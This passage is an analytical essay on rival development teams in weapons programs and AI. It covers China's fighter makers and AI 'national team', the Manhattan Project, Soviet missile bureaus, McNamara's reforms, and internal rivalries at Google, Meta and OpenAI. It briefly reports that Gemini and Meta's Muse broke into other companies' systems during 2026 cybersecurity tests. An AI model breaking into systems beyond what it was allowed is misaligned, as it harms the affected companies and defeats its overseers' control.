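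Shenyang then built a smaller stealth fighter, the FC-31 or J-31, which first flew in October 2012. The air force had not ordered it. *AVIC takes aim at the overseas market* (Zhao, 2014), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the Chinese aviation editor Wang Ya'nan, who called the fighter "undoubtedly a project on AVIC's own account". Wang expected countries such as Pakistan and Venezuela to be interested, but said AVIC first had to persuade China's own air force to accept the J-31, because foreign forces would otherwise lack confidence in it. Exports therefore gave Shenyang little independence from the customer that had turned it down. The J-31's chief designer, Sun Cong, still hoped the air force would buy it and that a later version would fly from aircraft carriers.

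The navy rescued the J-31 project. By November 2018, the government was paying to develop the J-31 as a naval fighter, according to *Avic's J-31 Fighter Is a Winner After All*. The navy already had a carrier fighter, the J-15, but it reportedly suffered from unstable flight control, which is especially dangerous during a carrier landing. Shenyang built both aircraft, so the J-15's faults gave it a customer for the J-31. Chengdu's J-20 reportedly competed for the navy's contract, but it was probably too heavy for its wing area to land slowly enough on a ship.

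The air force now wanted the J-31 as well. Perrett and Trimble think it had probably refused the aircraft eight to ten years earlier to save its resources for the J-10, which it needed urgently because most of its fighter squadrons flew obsolete aircraft. Once the navy was willing to pay for full development, the air force could get the J-31 more cheaply. The design became the J-35, as 19FortyFive's *J-35A vs. F-35* recounts.

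| Aircraft | Maker | Intended user | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-10 | Chengdu | Air force | Won a competition against Shenyang |
| J-20 | Chengdu | Air force | Won a competition against Shenyang |
| J-15 | Shenyang | Navy | Entered service, with reported control problems |
| J-31, later J-35 | Shenyang | Foreign buyers, then the navy and air force | Won government funding by 2018 |

### Who paid for the losing design

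Shenyang could withstand losing the competition because it still built other fighters for the air force and the navy. AVIC paid for the J-31 until the navy took over. AVIC is state-owned, so the public paid throughout, but in the early years the money did not come out of the air force's budget, which must have made the project easier for it to tolerate. AVIC has not published what it spent.

The two makers' other projects did compete for military money. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, reported that many people expected the military to cancel the J-11D, an improved version of an older Shenyang fighter. Chinese industry sources attributed this partly to the combined cost of finishing the J-11D and Chengdu's J-20. A documentary later presented the J-11D as having passed its state flight tests, and the same sources then expected production to go ahead.

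When the J-15 disappointed, the navy could turn to the J-31, a stealth design that had been flying for years. Without it, a replacement would have started much later. But nobody seems to have planned the J-31 as a fallback for the navy, and the navy could not simply buy the existing aircraft. Shenyang had designed it to weigh at most 25 tonnes, and the naval version would weigh about 30, according to unnamed sources of the Chinese news service Sina. The case supports letting a losing team keep working on its prototype, but it is weaker evidence for funding every losing team, because observers notice the rejected designs that later find a use and forget the others.

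The J-31's history also shows that China's military does not always act as one buyer. After the air force refused the aircraft, the navy could still choose it. If the air force had been the only customer, the J-31 might have remained a demonstrator. A merged AI project that served several government agencies would give rejected teams a similar second chance, whether or not the project's leaders wanted this.

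### Two aircraft without tails

In late December 2024, images of two new combat aircraft without tail fins appeared on Chinese social media within hours of each other. Observers attributed the larger one to Chengdu and the smaller one to Shenyang, partly because each flew beside an older aircraft from that maker. Janes reported that the smaller one seemed to have flown over Shenyang on 22 December. Foreign analysts call them the J-36 and the J-50. Łysoń (2026) noted in *Chiny szlifują myśliwiec szóstej generacji na oczach całego świata* that by August 2026 China had not officially confirmed even the name of the larger aircraft.

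It is still unclear whether the two aircraft are competing. TWZ's *What China’s Next Generation Stealth Jet Reveal Really Means*, written soon after the first sightings, considered it equally possible that they were rivals for one heavy-fighter program or belonged to separate programs. Later evidence suggests that they have different roles. Janes' *Front view of Chinese tailless stealth aircraft hints at long-range strike role* (2025) concluded from a photograph of Chengdu's aircraft, which showed two crew seats side by side, that it was a long-range fighter-bomber. Army Recognition, a trade publication, describes Shenyang's as designed for aircraft carriers. It also cites a December 2025 US Department of War report that describes the development of the two prototypes as parallel, although competing prototypes also develop in parallel.

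If the aircraft do have different jobs, the state can keep both makers busy without choosing between them. It would have less reason to fear that a losing team would break up, but it would also give up the comparison that a direct contest provides.

Both programs continued in 2026. In March, Meta-Defense's *The J-50 symbolizes the Chinese strategy between emerging demonstrator and industrial ramp-up* (2026) reported that Shenyang had released new photographs of its aircraft. In July, photographs showed what was presumably Chengdu's fifth prototype, with modified air intakes and engine nozzles, according to the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета (*Доработан китайский самолет шестого поколения J-36*, 2026). Claims that Chengdu had begun building the aircraft in small numbers remained unconfirmed. A fifth prototype suggests steady funding and a good deal of testing, but it does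 not show that Chengdu is winning a contest.

No public evidence shows that either maker has skipped tests to beat the other. This is only mildly reassuring, because China says so little about these programs that outsiders might never learn of a skipped test. The J-31, at least, shows no sign of haste, since Shenyang had built only two prototypes six years after the aircraft's first flight.

### The AI national team

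The Chinese government tried to divide up AI work in a way it had not done with fighters. On 15 November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four private companies to lead "open innovation platforms", according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from the American technology trade group USITO. Each platform would offer data, software and computing tools to smaller companies. Meng and Dai, in the South China Morning Post, called the four the first national champions in AI, and the group became known as the national team. The ministry added SenseTime in 2018.

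DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019), an analysis published at Stanford University, lists what each company received:

| Company | Field | Public resource opened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving vehicles | Places to test them |
| Alibaba | Smart cities | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech and language | The judicial system |
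| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

These were valuable prizes that only the state could give. Tencent, for instance, worked with a hospital centre in Shenzhen to screen residents for eye damage caused by diabetes. In return, the companies had to share data and software, support small businesses and report to the ministry every year.

By August 2019 the program had grown to 15 platforms and was still open to applicants. Each company proposed its own field, and experts chosen by the ministry judged whether the company could lead it. So the ministry was approving the companies' choices at least as much as it was assigning work. Membership gave no company a monopoly in its field. DigiChina found that the fields overlapped and that many of the companies already competed in one another's. It thought they would probably have built such platforms even without central planning.

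Other agencies had their own favourites. In March 2017 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had started a separate platform for computing, data and recognition software. Synced (2018), a technology publication, reports that Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and CloudWalk were to lead it. CloudWalk specialised in recognising faces, which was also SenseTime's main business, so two state agencies ended up supporting direct competitors. The industry ministry then announced that it would choose up to three companies in each of 17 fields, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’ to meet goal of global AI*. If it filled every place, it would have 51 favourites. (Alibaba owns the newspaper, as South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* discloses.)

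Local governments also took part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes alliances through which the state coordinates them with AI companies and universities. A state-affiliated Chinese institute counted 190 of these alliances in 2019, about twice as many as in 2017. Having so many sponsors made the program poorly suited to limiting competition, because a company that one ministry passed over could apply to another, much as Shenyang later turned from the air force to the navy.

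### What happened when language models arrived

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and can then write, translate, program and answer questions, so it does not fit into any one of the ministry's fields. A hospital, a court and a city government can all use the same model, and a company that builds a better one can take customers from the specialist companies in each field.

All five companies went on to build general language models, whatever field the ministry had approved for them, so the division of labour did not last. DeepSeek, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, could not have been on the list because it was founded only in 2023. It grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

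The list was partly right as a forecast, since Alibaba became one of China's leading developers of language models. State support may also have indirectly helped companies that were not on the list, for example by training engineers they later hired. But the ministry could not have known in 2017 which technology would matter most, and it could not reserve that technology for the companies it had chosen. The informal rule against duplication between Los Alamos and Livermore was easier to maintain, because one federal agency funded both laboratories and nobody else could legally buy a nuclear warhead.

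### Measures that speed companies up or slow them down

By 2026 China's government was influencing the contest mainly through the resources and permissions companies needed. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "state steering". Beijing can review companies' cybersecurity, restrict their use of data, buy their products, influence who receives computing power and require them to register their models. The essay argues that Beijing therefore has little need to seize a laboratory, and that doing so might drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

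The table gives the likely effect of each main measure on competition. These are judgements based on how the measures work, since nobody has measured their effects separately.

| Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Access to public data and test sites | Speeds up the chosen companies |
| State investment funds | Speed up recipients and keep more companies in the contest |
| State computing centres that rent out capacity | Speed up companies with few chips of their own |
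| Allocation of scarce chips | Speeds up some companies and slows others |
| Registration and evaluation of models | Slow down releases by every company |
| Limits on price cutting | Slow down competition on price, but not on capability |

The state has spent heavily to speed up AI companies. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, the agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest more in computing, and China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, provides for government purchases and leasing of computing services and for a national system to monitor and direct computing power.

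Control over computing may be the state's strongest lever, because American export restrictions have made advanced chips scarce in China. A ministry that allocated them could slow any company without closing it, and every company would have a reason to court that ministry, as Soviet designers courted their patrons. The essay lists compute allocation among the tools Beijing already has. But it also predicts that Beijing would tighten control of computing as one of its first steps in a crisis, which implies that the state does not yet ration it tightly.

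Local ambitions make it harder for the central government to slow the competition. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou all have strong AI companies, and a city that has subsidised one does not want the national government to favour another city's company. In July 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Provincial governments had good reason to invest in AI, since the central government had been telling them for years that it was a national priority.

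In May 2024 DeepSeek released a very cheap model, and within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent and Baidu had made two of its smaller ones free. Chinese officials call this kind of contest "involution", meaning that everyone works harder and nobody gains, but the campaign against it has targeted online platforms rather than AI companies. A revised law against unfair competition, in force since October 2025, forbids platforms from making merchants sell below cost. This protects shops and restaurants that sell through the platforms but does little to stop an AI company from giving away its own model.

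Even a strict limit on price cuts might not reduce racing. A company that cannot win customers with a lower price has more reason to build a more capable model, and higher prices would leave it more money to do so. Registration is the only measure in the table that could directly counter a loss of safety, because it can make a company wait until someone has checked its model. If the rule applies to everyone, no Chinese company falls behind another by being careful. But Chinese regulators designed their registration rules for chatbots mainly to control what the public is told, so the rules do less to address dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. A slow process would also delay Chinese companies relative to American ones, which gives the government a reason to keep it quick.

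### Prizes the state does not set

A fighter maker depends on the military for nearly all its income from combat aircraft and needs the military's approval to export them. AI companies, by contrast, can earn money from businesses and the public, raise it from private investors, and win prestige among programmers abroad who use their models.

Tullock's contest model, in which total spending rises in proportion to the prize, gives a rough idea of how much the state's share of the prize matters. Suppose two fighter makers compete for a prize of 100, of which the state controls 90 and foreign customers control 10. They spend 50 in total, but only 5 if the state withdraws its part. Suppose four AI companies also compete for a prize of 100, but the state controls only 20. They spend 75 in total, and still spend 60 if the state withdraws. The numbers are invented, but in the model the state can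 reduce total spending by at most the percentage of the prize it controls.

Besides withholding rewards, the Chinese state could deny a company a licence or take it over. A Cairo Review essay predicts that Beijing would consider harder measures if, for example, an indispensable laboratory resisted its guidance, a serious accident occurred or a war over Taiwan threatened. Even then, the essay predicts, the government would tighten licensing and place officials deeper inside companies before seizing any of them. This is one writer's forecast, not a published plan, but it is plausible because China relies on private companies to keep up with the United States, and stopping one would hurt that effort.

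The military also has less influence over AI companies than over fighter makers. The essay finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military industry, so the armed forces cannot yet choose a winner among them. If they did choose one, the losers would still have other customers. Their business would preserve alternatives in case the winner failed, as AVIC's money did for the J-31, but the losers could also keep competing in ways the military did not want.

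A merged AI project would resemble the fighter industry only if the government controlled most of the rewards its teams competed for. If the project continued selling models to the public and let each team keep part of the revenue, the teams would have income that the government could not take away by choosing another design.

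## What a single authority can do to restrain its own teams

A government that owns every team has the right to restrain them, but it still needs a means of doing so. Weapons programs have used seven:

| Instrument | How it restrains teams | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning missions | A team without the mission has less to win | The team keeps working in case the ruling changes, as the Army did with the Jupiter |
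| Releasing money in stages | A team must pass a review to get the next payment | Teams rush to have something to show at the review |
| Cancelling losers | The contest ends | The loser finds another sponsor, as Glushko did when he joined Chelomei |
| Rationing a shared input | No team can move faster than its share of test stands, nuclear material or computing power allows | The most powerful customer takes the largest share |
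| Independent testing | Skipping a precaution no longer helps a design that then fails the test | The testers depend on the teams for data, or compete with them |
| Merging teams | One leader settles disputes | That leader may come from one of the rival teams |
| Changing leaders' rewards | A leader gains by meeting a standard or helping a colleague | Speed is easier to see than care |

Most of these measures reduce competition or slow it down. Only independent testing and changing the rewards directly discourage teams from racing, so an authority could use all the others and still have teams that skip precautions.

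Outside investigators can do this work well. In June 1971 three cosmonauts died when the Soyuz 11 capsule lost its air on the way home. Ustinov, the party secretary for defence, appointed a commission under Keldysh, with a designer from a different bureau as deputy chair. According to NASA's history of the Soviet program, the commission traced the deaths to a valve that opened when the spacecraft's sections separated. Engineers could make the valve fail only by simulating every kind of abnormal condition at once. A reviewer who raised such a remote possibility before the flight would have struggled to persuade anyone to delay it.

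### How many teams to pay for

An authority first has to decide how many teams it wants. Economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied this in the 1950s. Suppose each route to a weapon has a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. Three routes all fail with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, so at least one succeeds 78.4 per cent of the time. The second route adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success, the third 14.4 and the fourth 8.6. The authority should stop adding routes when the next one costs more than the extra chance of success is worth.

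*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) examines an example about fighter aircraft in which Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, used the same 40 per cent. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months if the design proves good, or $100 million and 50 months if it doesn't. The air force finishes only one aircraft and picks a good design if it has one. The table gives the average results, some of them calculated here from Nelson's assumptions.

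| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Total cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two together | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three together | 78.4% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four together | 87.0% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | 78.4% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype saves both time and money. A third saves another four months for $2.8 million, which is worth paying if each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed. Scherer added the last row because Nelson had left out the option of trying designs in turn. That option is the cheapest, but it takes 19 months longer than testing three together. Scherer recalls that General Schriever, who ran the Thor program, denied any trade-off between time and money, saying the quickest approach was also the least expensive. In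 this example, that would be true of the second prototype but not the third.

An authority funding parallel designs should drop the extra ones once tests have shown which is best, before the expensive stage begins. If two prototypes prove good, finishing both would cost an extra $50 million and save no time. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) therefore recommends parallel work mainly when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Abernathy and Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) similarly describes continuing several approaches until a clear choice is possible. By this rule, the Defense Department should have chosen between the Thor and the Jupiter before it ordered both into production.

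The benefit shrinks if the routes share a weakness. Suppose all three need the same component, which works 80 per cent of the time, and each route has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding when it does. Each route still succeeds 40 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 per cent, compared with 78.4 per cent if the routes were independent.

These calculations leave out the teams' own interests, which is a more serious gap for an authority worried about racing. The calculations assume that teams report their results honestly, that losers disband without complaint, and that no team finishes early by skipping a test, so finishing early is purely a benefit.

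### Groves and the routes to the atomic bomb

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. A few weeks later he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb, and they said to within a factor of ten. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes his complaint that he was like a caterer who had to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

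The government began with five ways of making fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse". The project still cancelled its planned centrifuge plant that November. Centrifuges had been among the best prospects for separating uranium in December 1941, but they had proved too difficult.

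The Manhattan Project continued with two materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. One plant separated it with magnets, and another used gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through very fine barriers. Plutonium came from nuclear reactors. The Los Alamos laboratory, under Robert Oppenheimer, hoped to use either material in a gun design that fired one piece into another. A smaller group worked on implosion, which uses explosives to crush a plutonium core.

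By the spring of 1944, neither separation method was enriching uranium enough, and the first plutonium from a reactor was undergoing spontaneous fission five times as often as earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, a chain reaction would start before the two pieces of this plutonium came together, and the bomb would fizzle. The project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history.

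Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks. A history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes a new division under Robert Bacher to design an implosion bomb and another under George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. Groves stopped treating the uranium methods as competitors. On Oppenheimer's suggestion, he gave an engineering firm 90 days to build a plant for a third method, thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the start. In 1945 this plant enriched the uranium slightly, the gaseous diffusion plant enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel development assumed a manager picks a winner from a fixed list, and so overlooked the possibility of adding a method and combining rivals.

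### Why the wartime teams did not become permanent rivals

Nobody spent years trying to revive the plutonium gun, the way Glushko did with his propellants. The evidence against it was unusually clear, because the laboratory measured the fission rate repeatedly between April and July and kept getting the same result. The gun's engineers could also move to other work, because the uranium gun still needed finishing and implosion needed everyone who wasn't working on that.

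The project's structure also helped. Teams had little time to develop separate traditions, because the first bombs were ready less than three years after Groves's appointment. Groves was the only customer, so a rejected team could not sell its method elsewhere. Most important, no team had a future budget to defend. Many scientists expected to return to their universities after the war, and the magnets and the diffusion plant belonged to the same project.

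The shared danger mattered too, though probably less by 1944 than at the beginning. The project had started out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first. By the summer of 1944, Groves and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, thought Germany might surrender within a year. But the United States was still fighting Japan, and nobody at Los Alamos could treat the work as an ordinary career.

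Friction remained. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance at Los Alamos, did not get along with Seth Neddermeyer, the physicist who had started the implosion work. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Parsons's deputy, Kistiakowsky, had to deal with the implosion scientists in his place. Philip Abelson had developed thermal diffusion separately, for the Navy, and the project took it up only in the crisis of 1944. Edward Teller insisted on working on a hydrogen bomb, and a small group pursued it throughout the war, although Oppenheimer knew it could not be ready in time. After the war, when nuclear weapons had become a permanent business with annual budgets, Teller campaigned successfully for a second laboratory.

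This timing suggests that Groves succeeded partly because his project was temporary. A merged AI project expected to last for decades would lack that advantage, even under a capable director.

### McNamara's budget and the joint fighter

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, tried to impose lasting control on the services. With Charles Hitch, a RAND economist, he introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, which grouped spending by purpose and projected costs several years ahead. Polaris submarines, Minuteman missiles and Air Force bombers appeared under one heading, so the secretary could ask how many of each the country needed. Under Eisenhower, the budget director had asked much the same question about Polaris and learned that answering it was someone else's responsibility.

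The system gave McNamara better grounds for refusing a service's request. He limited the Air Force's planned B-70 bomber to a few prototypes, despite strong support in Congress. But the services kept their own staffs and promotion systems, and they still supplied much of the information his analysts used. Melvin Laird, the second secretary after McNamara, gave the services back much of the initiative in preparing budgets. The procedure outlasted McNamara, but its power to restrain the services depended heavily on whether the secretary wanted to use it that way.

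McNamara's joint fighter, the TFX, was less successful. The Air Force wanted a heavy aircraft that could fly long distances and attack at low altitude. The Navy wanted a lighter one that could land on a carrier and circle for hours to protect the fleet. In 1961 McNamara ordered them to develop a single design, which he expected to save about $1 billion. The services' evaluators preferred Boeing's proposal, but in November 1962 he chose General Dynamics's, partly because its Air Force and Navy versions had more parts in common. The Senate began investigating the decision the next year.

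The Navy's version, the F-111B, grew too heavy. In 1968 Vice Admiral Thomas Connolly told senators that no engine could make it a fighter, and Congress refused to pay for production. The Navy then bought the F-14, which used the same type of engine and the missile system developed for the F-111B. The Air Force flew its own version until the 1990s.

The Navy disliked the project, but it was also right about the weight, so its defiance alone does not explain the failure. McNamara had more success when he pressed the Air Force to buy the Phantom, a fighter the Navy was already flying. Making two services share a finished aircraft was easier than designing one around conflicting requirements. Later officials had two companies build competing prototypes before choosing the joint fighter that became the F-35.

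### One ministry for Soviet missiles

Khrushchev's 1957 reform abolished 141 Soviet ministries, by Budanov's count, and transferred much of their authority to 105 economic regions. According to RussianSpaceWeb, his successors reversed course in March 1965 and created specialised ministries, including one for missiles and spacecraft with the uninformative name Ministry of General Machine-Building. Chelomei, who had belonged to the aviation industry, now answered to the same minister as Korolev, Yangel and Glushko.

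The ministry could make rivals cooperate on a specific task. The October 1965 decree assigned the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon to Korolev and its rocket to Chelomei, but each man still had his own design for the upper stage. The minister, Sergei Afanasyev, ordered them to specify both options by 25 November. Engineers from the two bureaus studied the question together and recommended Korolev's stage, which performed better and would also fly on the N1. Korolev and Chelomei signed the agreement on 13 December.

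But the ministry left the bureaus intact, and four years later a contest between two of them over new ICBMs ended in a draw. The new ministry had removed one boundary between rivals, but the Moon program was still divided between ministries because Kuznetsov, who built the N1's engines, remained in the aviation ministry. The institute that developed solid-fuel missiles was also outside the new ministry's control from 1966, when it belonged to the Ministry of Defence Industry, according to the article *Ministry of General Machine-Building*.

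### Korolev's bureau under Glushko

In May 1974 the leadership went further and dismissed Vasily Mishin, Korolev's successor, while he was in hospital. It merged his bureau with Glushko's and put Glushko in charge. Afanasyev announced this to Mishin's deputies in two or three minutes and left. A month later Glushko suspended work on the N1.

The merger made sense in principle because it put the country's most experienced engine designers and its leading spacecraft designers in one organisation, Energia, and ended a quarrel that had lasted more than a decade. But it ended the quarrel by giving one side control of the other's work. No scientific council reviewed the decision to stop the N1, although two rockets with improved engines were ready to fly. Glushko had these and five others destroyed, along with the technical documents, and withdrew Mishin's pass to the bureau.

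Glushko also used his new position against Kuznetsov, a competitor outside the merger who had kept testing his improved engines at his own risk. The engines had to run for 600 seconds to pass, and 40 of them averaged at least 7,000 seconds without failing. In 1977 Glushko persuaded the government to end work on powerful liquid-fuel rocket engines at Kuznetsov's bureau and throughout the aviation ministry.

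Chelomei's bureau, Glushko's last major rival, stayed outside the merger and kept competing. Chelomei's patron, the defence minister Marshal Grechko, died in 1976, and Ustinov, an old opponent of Chelomei, took the post. Ustinov cancelled Chelomei's military space contracts and in 1981 helped transfer his most important branch to Energia. That December, seven years after the merger, a decree barred Chelomei from space work altogether.

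The program improved after 1974. The Salyut 6 space station, launched in 1977, received 16 crews without a death. Mishin had started work on the station and the new spacecraft that served it, so the merger explains only part of the improvement. Energia also spent years on a large rocket and a space shuttle, Buran. The government shelved the project in 1993, after it had cost 14 billion rubles and the rocket had been launched twice. The shuttle was mainly the leadership's response to the American one, so a separate rival bureau might not have prevented the waste.

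A government that put the head of one AI laboratory in charge of a merged project would take a similar risk. That person might end the internal race by shutting down the other teams' work, including safer or more promising methods.

### Advice, appeals and haste

The leaders who stopped the N1 rocket had to rely on experts who had a stake in the outcome. In March 1974 Mishin and Kuznetsov sent Brezhnev a report on the rocket's failures. Hoping to protect Kuznetsov, Mishin agreed to share the blame for the fourth explosion, although the official commission had explained it differently. Brezhnev passed the report to Ustinov, who consulted several chief designers, including Glushko, who was well qualified to judge the rocket but stood to gain if it failed. Leonid Smirnov, who had chaired the Military-Industrial Commission, said in 1991 that even the leadership had expected the next launch to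 succeed. That may be hindsight, but nobody had arranged a test that could show whether the rocket would work without trusting one of the rivals.

A team that loses a decision can also appeal to someone the authority cannot ignore. McNamara could overrule the Navy but not Congress, which voted the money. According to some accounts, Mishin kept his job through years of failures because Andrei Kirilenko, a senior party leader, protected him. Groves had less trouble with such appeals, partly because his project was so secret that very few members of Congress knew its purpose. Secrecy strengthened his control, but it would also have hidden a bad decision from anyone who could correct it.

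Even a well-informed principal may not want to slow its teams down. In the autumn of 1965 Korolev's engineers worried about launching cosmonauts on Chelomei's rocket, which burned toxic propellants. They suggested sending the crew up on a smaller, proven rocket and transferring them in orbit. The anniversary of the Revolution was two years away, and senior ministry officials still seem to have favoured the direct launch, which was simpler and faster. Their preference was defensible, because the transfer required a spacewalk, which was also dangerous, and the ministry kept the smaller rocket as a fallback.

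Groves was in an even greater hurry. He skipped pilot plants and built factories before the research was finished. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he once changed the design of the diffusion barriers when a factory to make them was almost complete. He was also reluctant to use scarce plutonium for a full test of the implosion bomb, and Oppenheimer had to ask him for it.

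## Rival teams inside single AI companies

Groves controlled every route to the bomb and was reluctant to slow any of them. The chief executive of an AI company has similar control on a smaller scale. He pays all the teams, decides how much computing power each one gets, and can merge or close a team without asking a legislature. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used this control since 2023. Each company is therefore a small test of how a merged project might work, though an imperfect one because the four companies were also competing with one another.

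### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google set up Google Brain, a research group in California, in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. It kept them separate for the next nine years. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent several of those years negotiating for more independence, until Google refused.

Both groups built large language models. A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train such a model is

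C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needed about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Brain's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens and needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴, roughly four times as many.

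DeepMind built Chinchilla to show that laboratories were making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Google's PaLM was one of these models, but the two teams published within a week of each other in the spring of 2022, by which time Google had already paid for PaLM's training. Closer contact between the teams might have saved some of that computing power. But a single team committed to very large models might never have funded an experiment to test whether they were too large. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, recalled in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to split computing power, people and ideas this way.

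Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged Google Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his announcement he mentioned safety and responsibility, but he mainly argued that a single team with Google's computing resources would make faster progress.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind took charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Unlike Glushko, who had also led one side before taking over the whole in the Soviet merger of 1974, Hassabis did not shut down the other side's work. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting directly to Pichai, and helped lead the development of Gemini, the unit's first family of models. In 2024 Google moved more of its model builders into the unit, and later the Gemini app team. Google DeepMind was still building Gemini in 2026.

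The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind seems to have done more to remove internal rivals than the other company mergers. The old laboratories no longer had separate language models to promote, although outsiders cannot easily observe what loyalties remain. Google still competed with other companies. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety document, and explained the delay by calling the release experimental. In September 2026, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nothing connects either episode to the old rivalry between Brain and DeepMind.

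### Meta's repeated reorganisations

Meta founded its research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and added a product group for generative AI in February 2023. That year, the technology publication The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that two research teams building separate language models, OPT and LLaMA, had fought over computing power. The dispute reportedly contributed to departures from the LLaMA team.

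In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers, and the next month the company split its AI product group in two. On 30 June its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put all the AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Meta had just paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Wang's company, Scale AI. In August Wang divided the organisation into four groups, for the largest models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. TBD Lab, the group building the largest models, consisted mostly of expensive new recruits.

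Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs from the other groups and spared TBD Lab. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. In December the New York Times reported, again citing unnamed people, that Wang disagreed with two senior executives about whether the new models should first serve Meta's social networks and advertising or catch up with OpenAI and Google.

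In January 2026 Zuckerberg created Meta Compute, a company-wide organisation for building and managing computing capacity. In March, according to an internal memo reported by the Wall Street Journal, Meta set up an applied AI engineering group under its chief technology officer, outside Wang's organisation. Zuckerberg had gathered the AI teams under Wang less than a year earlier.

If the anonymous accounts are right, Meta's teams kept competing for computing power and influence even though they had the same owner. Google had its merged teams build one model together, while Meta brought in a new team and ranked it above the old ones. This may explain much of the difference between the two companies, although Meta's teams also had a weaker product to defend, which gave them more reason to blame one another.

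In August 2026 Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a cybersecurity test. KTVU reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration in testing by Irregular, an outside security firm. By that account, the failure arose between Meta and its contractor. There is no public evidence that a Meta team dropped a safety test to beat another team at the company.

### Why computing power is a strong lever

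Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. No company has enough of them for every project its researchers want to try, so somebody has to choose which projects get them. A team cannot easily buy its own processors, and it cannot hide a large training run from the people who manage the machines, because the software that assigns jobs records how many processors each one uses and for how long. If the chief executive changes his mind about a project, the managers can lower the team's quota or stop its job the same day.

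AI companies can divide resources between rival teams more precisely than Soviet leaders could. Kuznetsov had to wait for new test stands, whereas a company can move processors from one team's model to another's much faster.

How a company allocates processors also affects how its teams behave. David Luan, who worked on language models at Google and later led a competing company, recalled in a 2024 podcast that Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on processors, so anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade about twenty colleagues to give up their own work. This protected small projects from a powerful manager, but Luan thought it was one reason OpenAI got ahead in language models. At OpenAI, senior leaders decide. Greg Brockman, its president, called the process an exercise in "pain and suffering" in a 2025 interview. He said that the chief executive and the head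 of applications divide the processors between research and products, and that the research leaders then divide the research share.

Neither method guarantees care. A principal who wants careful work has to make the allocation depend on safety tests as well as on performance.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years.

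OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which is much less than the fifth of its total computing power that people often remember. A fixed amount becomes a small share of a fast-growing supply. As an invented example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, used 100 units in the next year and then doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units over four years, and the promised 20 units would be 1.3 per cent of that total.

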